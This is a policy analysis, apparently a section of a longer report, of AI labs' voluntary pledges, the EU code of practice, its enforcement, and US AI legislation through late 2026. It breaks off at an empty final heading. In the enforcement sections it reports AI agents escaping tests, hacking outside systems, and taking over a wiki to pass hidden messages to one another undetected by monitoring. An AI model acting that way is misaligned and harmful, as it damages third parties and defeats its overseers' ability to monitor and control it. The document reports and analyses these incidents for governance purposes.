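The polls used different questions, so the small differences between their results mean little. About two-thirds of Americans doubted the government at each signing, and distrust that hardly changed can't explain much of the difference between one round of commitments and another. It could still have been a reason for every round, because the companies might not have felt any need to make promises if most people had trusted the government to control AI.

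The threat of federal law has varied, but the content of companies' promises hasn't tracked it very well. In September 2026 the threat was weak. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that, on the day of the signing, Trump said he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology and the vice president spoke of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Yet companies agreed to outside auditors in this round, which they had not done when Biden was threatening them with action.

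Alarm is a better explanation. In the summer of 2026 several labs' models had broken into other organisations' systems, and Rugaber and colleagues describe the White House meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears about AI. Besides Congress, the companies had to worry about lawsuits, which people harmed by a model can bring without waiting for a new law. Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and OpenAI already faced a class action over one of the break-ins.

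The 2026 round looks like the start of a backlash, in which an alarming event leads companies to restrain themselves, but so far the restraint is missing. Companies can sign a pledge because they intend to change or because they hope to calm people down, and as of December 2026 there is not enough evidence to tell which. If the labs publish demanding standards in January and an auditor then forces one of them to delay a model, there will be a strong case for the backlash hypothesis. However, OpenAI had already halted a model's rollout over safety concerns the day before the signing, so a future delay would not necessarily be due to the accord.

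In Maxwell and colleagues' model, companies offer just enough to stop citizens campaigning for a law, and they can offer less when citizens expect little from a law. The accord fits this fairly well, since its steps were familiar and it had no penalties. But the model assumes that companies want to avoid regulation, and two of the six signatories had asked Congress for binding rules that year. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the accord was perhaps a fallback, because the administration opposed a law. For the other four, it may have been the preferred outcome.

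Public opinion may also have influenced the form of the accord. Gallup found that far more Americans wanted independent experts to test AI than wanted the government to do it, and the accord relies on auditors instead of federal inspectors. Still, an administration that disliked regulation would probably have chosen private auditors whatever the polls showed.

People who rely on a company's pledge instead of a law have to trust the company rather than the regulator. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, write that the new system depends on the public trusting enormous companies to police themselves. Most Americans don't have much confidence in AI companies either, so a pledge is an odd way to address distrust. The 2023 commitments had a similar problem. Earning public trust was one of their three stated aims, and four of the eight promises came under it,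 but companies did not have to show the public how they had kept most of them.

### Pledges as drafts of later law

Supporters of voluntary commitments can argue that they were meant as a first step. Governments often don't know enough to write good rules for a new technology, and companies can try out different ways of meeting a commitment before governments write one into law. The 2023 signatories expected regulation to replace their promises. Zuckerberg said of the 2026 accord that "this is a start". Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, defends the accord for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, as a path toward a standard for self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves important questions open.

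The promise to test models is the best example of a pledge becoming law. Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, reported in January that AI companies would have to start reporting their safety tests to the government. The act gives presidents emergency powers over industry, and Biden used it in an executive order, so he didn't need Congress. Six months after the first seven companies promised to test their models and share information on risks, part of that promise was compulsory.

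The government later rescinded the order, but the voluntary commitments stayed in place, even though they were supposed to apply only until there were rules. A law passed by Congress would have been harder to undo.

The 2023 commitments were also poor drafts for a law, because the three-page White House document did not specify what would count as breaking them. Companies promised to "empower" their safety teams and protect children, without saying how anyone would know whether they had. The two researchers who scored the companies disagreed on about a quarter of their 480 first judgements, largely because the wording was ambiguous, and a court would have had the same trouble. Wang and colleagues recommend commitments that are specific, fit each company's role in the industry and come with public evidence of compliance. The White House did some of this in 2024, when it secured promises on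 sexual images made without people's consent and gave companies such as Meta and Microsoft different tasks.

The accord of 2026 is a better draft of a law in one respect, since a legislator could easily turn "hire an external auditor by 31 December" into a legal duty. But pledges can also make a law less likely. NIH's guidelines on gene-splicing made it easier for Congress to drop its bills in the late 1970s, and something similar could happen with AI. After the signing, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the solutions in an earlier report by the House's AI task force were obsolete and that consensus on them had been "elusive". Duball calls the accord a stopgap, and if it seems to work, there will be less pressure for a permanent solution.

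### Signed and partly kept

All the companies reached level two on the acceptance scale by signing, but only some reached level three by carrying out a pledge. OpenAI and Anthropic have the strongest case for level three on the 2023 commitments because they gave a government body access to their models. Most of the other companies published too little to show whether they carried out a pledge. The first real evidence on the 2026 accord should come in January.

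The capture hypothesis explains the terms of the accord well. The companies helped draft it, and they will write the standards and hire the auditors. As with Responsible Care, there was no regulator to capture, but the government accepted rules that the industry could shape. The backlash hypothesis explains the timing of the 2026 round, though it also requires the companies' conduct to improve afterwards. The legitimacy hypothesis is hard to test here, since companies that promise to police themselves are not accepting anyone else's authority. The October reporting notice is the closest test, because companies must decide whether to obey a body that has stated no penalties and whose legal basis is uncertain. If they report their incidents, they will do so either because they think the government is entitled to know or because they expect it to find out.

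## The European code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a company that refuses to sign it still has to obey the EU's AI Act, whereas companies that break their White House promises face no penalty. The Act binds every company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, meaning a model that can do many different tasks and work inside many products. Companies that sign and follow the code can use it to show that they meet the Act's requirements, while others have to show this some other way, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

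The Commission, the EU's executive, promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that they could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. These incentives make a signature on the code harder to interpret than one on the White House accord. A company may have signed because it accepts the Commission's authority, or because signing was the easiest way to comply with a law it could avoid only by giving up its European customers.

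### What the code requires

The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The transparency chapter contains a form where companies can record the model details that the Act requires them to document. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025), the copyright chapter has five measures, one of which is to find and respect website owners' reservations of rights when collecting material from the web. Both chapters are for every company that provides a general-purpose model.

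The safety and security chapter is only for the few companies whose models are advanced enough to cause harm on a large scale, which the Act calls systemic risk. The examples in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) include biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. A company that signs this chapter has four main duties:

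- Assess the risks and test for them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the dangers to consider include collusion between a model and other AI systems.
- Reduce the risks it finds. The code's examples, which *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) lists, include filtering the training data, monitoring what goes into and comes out of the model, training it to refuse certain requests, and releasing it to vetted users first.
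- Protect the model against theft and attack.
- Report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The deadline is five days for a cybersecurity breach and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

These duties partly overlap with the Seoul commitments, but the Commission can check whether companies carry them out. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarises the rules, in force since 10 August 2026, on how companies must give the Commission access to a model and how the Commission can appoint independent experts.

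Day to day, the system still relies heavily on what companies report about themselves. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament had written an open letter to EU leaders asking for the capacity to verify companies' claims, such as test results. Verification may not be enough. The chemical industry's certifiers achieved little because they had no firm target to enforce, and the code asks for safety measures "proportionate" to the risks, which leaves much to judgement.

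### Who signed and who refused

About 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025, the day before the Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect. Signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral. TechInformed noted that the list had no Chinese companies.

Meta refused to sign any part of the code, though it still had to comply with the Act. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", that the code created legal uncertainties for developers, and that some of its measures went far beyond the Act (Euronews, 2025). The last complaint is reasonable in principle, because a code that the regulator treats as the normal way to comply can become close to law without a vote.

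Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and accused the rest of the code of "overreach". It therefore has to show by other means that it complies with the Act on transparency and copyright. The choice makes commercial sense because xAI had already promised in Seoul to write a safety framework, so the safety chapter probably added fewer new obligations, while the copyright chapter limits how a company gathers training data.

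Several of these companies had also decided whether to sign American promises:

| Company | White House commitments, 2023 | European code, 2025 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| Meta | Signed | Refused | Signed |
| xAI | Did not sign | Safety and security chapter only | Signed through its owner, SpaceX |

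Meta signed the promises that no law enforces but refused to sign the European code, which a regulator could hold it to. One company's choices could be a coincidence, but Kaplan's complaint about legal uncertainty makes sense only for a document with legal consequences. Amazon and Microsoft signed the code but not the accord, so not all companies prefer the weaker promise.

### Did the companies weaken the text?

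Thirteen experts appointed by the Commission began drafting the code in September 2024, and about 1,000 participants could comment in meetings and workshops. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, investigated the process using interviews and lobbying papers. They concluded that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and had weakened the rules on advanced AI, as Euronews (2025) reported. According to CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*, the campaigners said the Commission gave privileged access to Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI.

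Others made similar complaints during the drafting. In March 2025 members of the European Parliament urged Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, to reject any code that did not protect society from systemic risks, according to ANSA (2025). Reporters Without Borders then quit the consultations over "the exorbitant weight of industry", as De La Feld (2025) reported. In *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, Kroet (2025) reported plans for a complaint to the EU's Ombudsman alleging that the consultancies supporting the drafting had conflicts of interest. At the end of June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access in the final stage.

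The drafters presented the process as open. In their opening statement to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs and vice-chairs of the working groups invited written comments from participants and observers, and pointed them to a website meant to make the text easier to follow. The Commission stressed that independent experts had written the code, and described the third draft as more streamlined than the earlier ones.

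Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some people in civil society praised the process as inclusive but found it too fast and too technical to follow easily. The third draft came out on 11 March, and comments were due on 30 March. A small charity usually can't put lawyers and engineers on a document like that for 19 days, as a large company can, even if both have the same right to comment.

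The evidence that companies had better access is fairly good, but how much they gained from it is less clear. Campaigners say Meta had privileged access, yet it attacked the second draft as "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, and it refused to sign the final version. The US government's mission to the EU also sent the Commission a letter opposing the code, so the text can't have been everything the industry wanted.

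A code that Meta disliked could still be weaker than the public needed. To prove capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, someone would have to compare the drafts with a definite account of the public interest and show that the companies caused the difference. Virkkunen did not help the Commission's case when she urged companies to sign. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quoted her as saying, "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the Code is aligned with their needs."

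### Enforcement begins

The Act applied to these companies for a year before the Commission could punish them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, demand information, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told MLex (2026) that fines were the most the AI Office could impose and that it could not restrict a model's sale, but the open letter to EU leaders listed removal from the market among the available steps.

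The Commission first used its new powers in late August, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It asked some leading developers how they prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright law. A company that ignores a request gets a second one, and then risks a fine.

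The copyright questions suggest that many companies had not taken the law very seriously in its first year. The Act requires developers to publish a summary of the data used to train each model, but many had published summaries with little detail or no summary at all. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) noted that models released before 2 August 2025 have a transition period, so some of these developers may have had a legal excuse.

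The Commission was also dealing with a series of incidents in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had broken out of tests. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and a model from Anthropic had got into the systems of three organisations. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July.

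In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about a different case. The company's agents had taken over a disused German-language wiki for two months and written about 18,000 posts, partly to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this after the company's monitoring and the AI Office had both missed it. OpenAI's leadership knew for weeks before saying anything publicly.

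The Commission would not say when the wiki report arrived, although the Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay". It is unclear which deadline in the code applied, because the agents stole nothing and nobody has demonstrated any harm. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about remedies. The fact that OpenAI sent a report is therefore little evidence of whether it met its obligations.

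Both companies also gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November the Commission asked for more information, including the number of incidents, whether they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

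In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

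### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The investigations could fail because the Act may not cover the model involved. It exempts research, testing and development on models that a company has not yet put on the market or into service, and its duty to report serious incidents falls on providers of models already on the market. OpenAI said that the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal one it had never released. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the most consequential AI security incident so far probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. Scannell told Euronews that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent as in service because it had escaped during development.

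Supporters of enforcement point out that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and that an escaped model is operating in the real world. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) describes a Euronews interview in which an unnamed Commission official accepted that the Commission would not enforce the Act during tests, but argued that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

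The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, argues that OpenAI had duties under the Act because one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. This argument needs no new interpretation of the law, but it applies only where a released model took part, and people could still dispute how much that model contributed.

The Commission also told MLex that internal use of a model, such as testing, might count as placing it on the market. This would settle the problem, but it would also bring much ordinary research under the Act and leave little of the exemption. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said the Commission's plan to decide case by case was "not enough for legal certainty". He thinks the Act would need updating if the exemption turned out to be very broad.

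Küsters regards the gap as structural, because the most demanding tests of a model's capabilities take place before its release. He contrasts this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. If he is right about the law, an AI lab could sell its models in Europe while the Commission had no authority over its unreleased ones. Seed companies, by contrast, had to move their field trials abroad to escape European rules.

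Lawyers and analysts have publicly argued for the exemption. The Commission has not published OpenAI's or Anthropic's replies, so it isn't known whether either company relies on the exemption.

### The same companies in Brussels and Washington

Pew's polling showed that people around the world trust the US less than the EU to regulate AI. OpenAI and Anthropic also deal with the US government, so if public trust in a regulator made companies more cooperative, the two labs should have been more open with the EU than with the US.

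Anthropic's conduct before August 2026 seems to point the other way. It had agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute direct access to its models, but it was under pressure to let EU institutions use Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. According to IAPP, it declined a meeting about the model with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because of the short notice. Regnier responded that the Commission would secure access, if needed, once its enforcement powers began. However, Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency, reports that Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos.

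OpenAI, meanwhile, offered the Commission access to a new model without waiting for the enforcement powers. The two companies faced the same regulator and the same European public, so trust in the regulator cannot explain why one was more willing to cooperate.

The two governments also reacted similarly to the summer's incidents. Virkkunen confirmed the Commission's requests in a speech on 14 October. On the same day, the US Federal Trade Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands for documents about safety incidents, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny cites.

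None of this isolates the effect of trust, because the EU and the US differ in too many other ways. The EU has a binding law written for these models, with fines that grow with a company's sales, while the White House accord has no penalties. A lab that defied the Commission could also lose European customers. The labs are American, and the US government has sided with them, accusing the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code. Even if the labs had obeyed every European request and ignored every American one, the fines would explain it at least as well as public trust.

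A change over time would be better evidence. If Europeans lost trust in the AI Office while the law and the fines stayed the same, and the labs then became less cooperative, the loss of trust would be a plausible cause. Nobody can make that comparison yet, because enforcement began only four months ago.

Most of the leading American labs reached level two on the acceptance scale by signing the code, and OpenAI's incident report is a partial step toward level three. Level five is still in doubt. OpenAI and Anthropic answered the Commission's formal requests, as the law required, but their voluntary documents had not satisfied the Commission. The Commission has not yet announced a fine or forced a lab to change a model, so the companies have not had to show that they will obey when doing so hurts their business.

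The threat of fines explains this record better than any of the three hypotheses. The capture hypothesis fits Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI, which reportedly had privileged access to the drafting and then signed, but it doesn't fit Meta, which had the same access and refused to sign. xAI signed only part of the code, which suggests that companies accept the rules that burden them least, whoever wrote them.

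The backlash hypothesis does not explain the code, because the EU passed the Act and the companies signed before any of the 2026 break-ins. Alarm influenced what the Commission asked about in August, but the Commission's powers were already due to begin that month.

Meta's refusal to sign the code gives the legitimacy hypothesis some support, since the company objected that the code went beyond what the law allowed. But that was Meta's own judgement, and the public's greater trust in the EU did not change it. A year later Meta signed the less trusted government's accord, which asked for much less.

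## American AI law from 2024 to 2026

Meta had complained about unworkable rules before it refused to sign the European code. In 2024 it wrote to Scott Wiener, a California state senator whose bill SB 1047 would have put legal duties on companies that build the largest AI models. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Meta objected to "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" (developers who let anyone download their models).

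Under the bill, developers would have sent their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could hold them liable if a model they directly controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. They would also have needed a way to turn such models off, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Several labs had already written safety plans and had promised in Seoul to keep doing so, so the main change would have been making the plans enforceable.

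### Two letters on the same day

On 21 August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote to California about the bill. OpenAI (2024) opposed it, arguing that only the federal government had the expertise to handle national security risks such as chemical and nuclear weapons. It also warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and that engineers would leave California. It cited President Biden's executive order and the voluntary commitments of 2023 as evidence that Washington was making progress, although the companies had made those commitments to fill the gap until regulation arrived.

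Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) quotes Wiener's reply that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". This is slightly overstated, since OpenAI objected to giving state agencies responsibility for national security risks, but it did not argue that any of the safety duties was a mistake. The federal bills it had endorsed, which would have supported a testing institute, research computing and AI education, asked much less of companies than SB 1047 did.

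Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. By then the legislature had adopted many of the company's amendments. The original bill would have created a state division to issue detailed guidance and let officials enforce the law before any harm occurred. Legislators removed the division, but Anthropic still worried that the attorney general could seek court orders before any harm occurred and that a state agency could set binding requirements for auditors. It also thought the deadlines for reporting incidents were too short and the whistleblower protections open to abuse.

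Google predicted that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", Local News Matters reported. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

Newsom vetoed the bill in September. He objected in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. About three in five Americans already doubted that their government could regulate AI effectively. This distrust did not lead Google, Meta or OpenAI to accept the bill, or Newsom to sign it.

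### Three state laws that ask for less

California, New York and Illinois have since passed narrower laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It requires them to report incidents within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 goes furthest, because from 2028 it will require annual independent audits, which no other state does, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

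Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that his company helped to pass all three. This was a modest position for Anthropic, which had warned in its 2024 letter that companies required only to be open about their safety practices could adopt very weak ones and face nothing worse than public disapproval. Amodei argues that nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. He also says transparency laws felt like all that was politically possible.

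OpenAI changed its view of state law more than Anthropic did. By 2026 Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, was describing state laws as a bridge to a national standard. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that he thought each law should require independent audits, a public safety framework and incident reporting. OpenAI still wanted to reserve national security and highly technical reviews for the federal government, as it had in 2024.

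### Attempts to override the states

In 2025 some politicians tried to block state AI regulation without any federal law to replace it, and Amodei publicly opposed the effort. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a House draft that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. In exchange, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would undergo audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

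The 2016 chemicals law blocked state rules one chemical at a time, and only once the EPA took up that chemical. The June draft would have suspended a whole class of state laws at once, so states would have had to trust that the federal audits would work.

In July, Obernolte, Trahan and the Republican Scott Franklin introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would set national standards for audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with duties that depend on a developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It would also override state laws on the most advanced models. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

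### A licence in all but name

While Congress debated, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which labs would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

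Anthropic's withdrawal is the clearest case of an AI lab obeying an order against its own interests. The company went without its best products for 19 days on the orders of a government that most Americans did not trust to regulate AI. But it had little choice, so its compliance does not show that it considered the order legitimate. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, so the public could not easily judge it.

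### Who could stop a model

The labs' own plans differ most over whether anyone could stop them from releasing a model. Pielemeier and colleagues compared the main policy statements of five companies:

| Company | Who could stop a release |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new government agency, if the model posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm |
| Microsoft (2023 plan) | A new regulator, which would license models before companies deployed them |
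| OpenAI | Not stated; an existing federal centre would do the testing |
| Google | The developer would certify its own model to an industry-funded body |
| Meta | Nobody; the plan rejects review before release |

Google has proposed a Federal AI Regulation Organization (FARO), which the government would supervise. Developers would certify any "significantly more capable" model to FARO before releasing it. Established audit firms would check each company once a year, at first mostly for whether it had followed its own stated process, much as Responsible Care's certifiers did. FARO most resembles the nuclear operators' institute, which worked well because a federal regulator could close a plant. Google's plan does not give the government a similar power over models.

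Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, would instead give the government models and technical staff while the models are still being trained. He argues that delaying a release "even by a month" could cost the United States its lead. Officials might learn of a danger earlier than under the other plans, but they would have no means of acting on it. The plan doesn't mention outside audits, although Meta agreed to one when it signed the White House accord.

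OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and none of their 2026 plans clearly lets the government block a model. Anthropic cautiously supported the bill and would give the government that power. The companies' public statements have become much more favourable to regulation, but they still disagree about enforcement along roughly the same lines as in 2024. OpenAI's position may be changing. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that its co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued on 30 November for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with labs proving their safeguards before they cross each threshold.

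### Anthropic's confidential draft

Anthropic's record is less consistent than it appears in the table. In June it published a framework for regulating advanced AI, and in October Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. The draft was weaker than the framework in several ways. At the end of November, Amodei published principles that were stricter than the draft.

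| | June framework | October draft bill | November essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a model | An agency can block it | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal court | The government can block training or release |
| Evaluators | No financial ties to the lab, and a system for assigning them | Certify themselves; labs may pay them | Independent auditors, plus evaluators working inside the lab |
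| State laws | Give way only to an equally strict federal law | Give way if they govern the most advanced models | Can go further in most areas |

*Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes a draft bill that would let the government act only against a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. An evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it.

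The Commerce Department would then have to make its own case in court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that judges would not defer to the department or the evaluators. They would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. The EPA lost its asbestos ban under a similar burden of proof. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell judges to consider the harm of allowing the release. He also thought it would make models harder to stop than they are under existing law, because it would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending them over catastrophic risks.

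The draft also gave the department no power to set standards for evaluators. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Anthropic had wanted to prevent this "evaluator shopping" in the June framework, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that congressional offices had asked what the company's ideas would look like as a bill. He said the draft left out some of what Anthropic ultimately wants in law, partly because Amodei's newer proposals were so recent. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that a company may circulate less than its ideal bill but thinks this draft was a poor place to start. His objection is persuasive,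 since a legislator is unlikely to demand more of a company than its own draft does. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Cimino promised to revise the language on state law after the criticism.

### The charge of capture

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". He argued that audits and assessments are fixed costs that a big lab with a single family of models can absorb but a small company adapting many models cannot. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports that Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley have also argued that a slowdown could freeze the leading labs' advantage. Rivals have a similar suspicion, and Pielemeier and colleagues cite Cohere, which develops AI models for businesses, as one of those pushing back.

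Carpenter and Moss would call regulation captured only if the industry's own efforts had shifted policy away from the public interest and towards the industry. Congress has not passed a law, so nobody can yet show that policy has shifted. We can still ask whether the proposals would do what Sacks fears.

His point about fixed costs is correct as arithmetic. A $5 million audit would cost 0.05% of revenue for a lab with $10 billion in revenue and 10% for a start-up with $50 million. A threshold removes most of the problem. Under New York's threshold of $500 million, no covered company would pay more than 1% of its revenue for that audit. The FRONTIER Act's duties also vary with a developer's size, and Anthropic's June proposal covers only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. In 2024 Anthropic told Newsom that SB 1047 would fall on "larger entities like Anthropic"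 and largely exempt smaller ones.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it exempted smaller models. A law with a high threshold leaves out models that could be dangerous, and one with a low threshold burdens small companies, so sponsors will face one complaint or the other. Meta's opposition to the rules also counts against Sacks's claim that they are meant to burden small rivals. Meta could pay for audits as easily as OpenAI could, so if that were the purpose, Meta should want the rules too.

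The argument that a waiting period would freeze the lead is harder to dismiss. Amodei proposes that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. If every lab waits equally long, a company six months behind will stay six months behind. Dave Karpf points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei first called for a slower pace. But a rival below the threshold could use the wait to catch up, so the effect depends on where Congress sets the threshold.

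Carpenter and Moss also ask for a definite account of the public interest, which is usually the hardest part to agree on. Anthropic supplied one in its June framework. Compared with that framework, the October draft was closer to the industry's position on who certifies the auditors, who can pay them and who can stop a model. This is better evidence of capture than anything Sacks offers, but only of an attempt. The draft leaked, safety campaigners attacked it, and six weeks later Anthropic was asking for more oversight than it had in June.

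### Anthropic's distrust of its own regulator

Fear of the government is another explanation for the October draft. Mowshowitz, quoted by Hashim, thought Anthropic was more afraid of the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than worried about the government's ability to enforce them against everyone. Hashim describes the draft as the work of a company that "a capricious executive branch" had targeted. In June the Commerce Department had made Anthropic withdraw its best models, and the draft would have put the same department in charge, so Anthropic might well have wanted a judge involved.

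If this is right, the lab's own distrust of the regulator, rather than the public's, reduced the oversight it would accept. In June, Amodei already wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", and the chemical industry complained similarly about the EPA's reversals. However, Anthropic has not given this as its reason. Fear of the administration could explain the October draft, but it does not explain why Amodei again wanted strong government powers, including the power to block models, by the end of November under the same president.

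### Why the labs say they need a law

In November Amodei wrote, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." He argues that a lab that slows down alone loses customers to one that doesn't, and that some agreements that would help are legally difficult without government support. The chemical industry's voluntary program, Responsible Care, did not solve a similar collective action problem, which supports Amodei's case for a law.

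Critics can reply that a lab which believes its own warnings could do more by itself, and Anthropic has done some of this. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's, as some bank supervisors do. By the end of November, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), it had begun working with evaluators, pushed back its release schedule, and delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks. Six weeks is a real sacrifice in such a competitive market, but the company chose the length of the delay and could drop the arrangement, neither of which a law would allow.

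Finding independent evaluators is also difficult. Amodei suggested METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, but Olson reports that sceptics point to its many financial and personal ties to Anthropic. Many safety organisations employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff and accept free use of the labs' models. Gallup found that Americans would rather have AI tested by independent experts than by the government, but they might think differently if the experts had recently worked for the lab. Olson concludes that distrust of the labs makes quick oversight unlikely. His evidence comes mainly from investors, executives and officials, many of whom already dislike regulation, so it shows little about the wider public.

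### Did distrust change the labs' minds?

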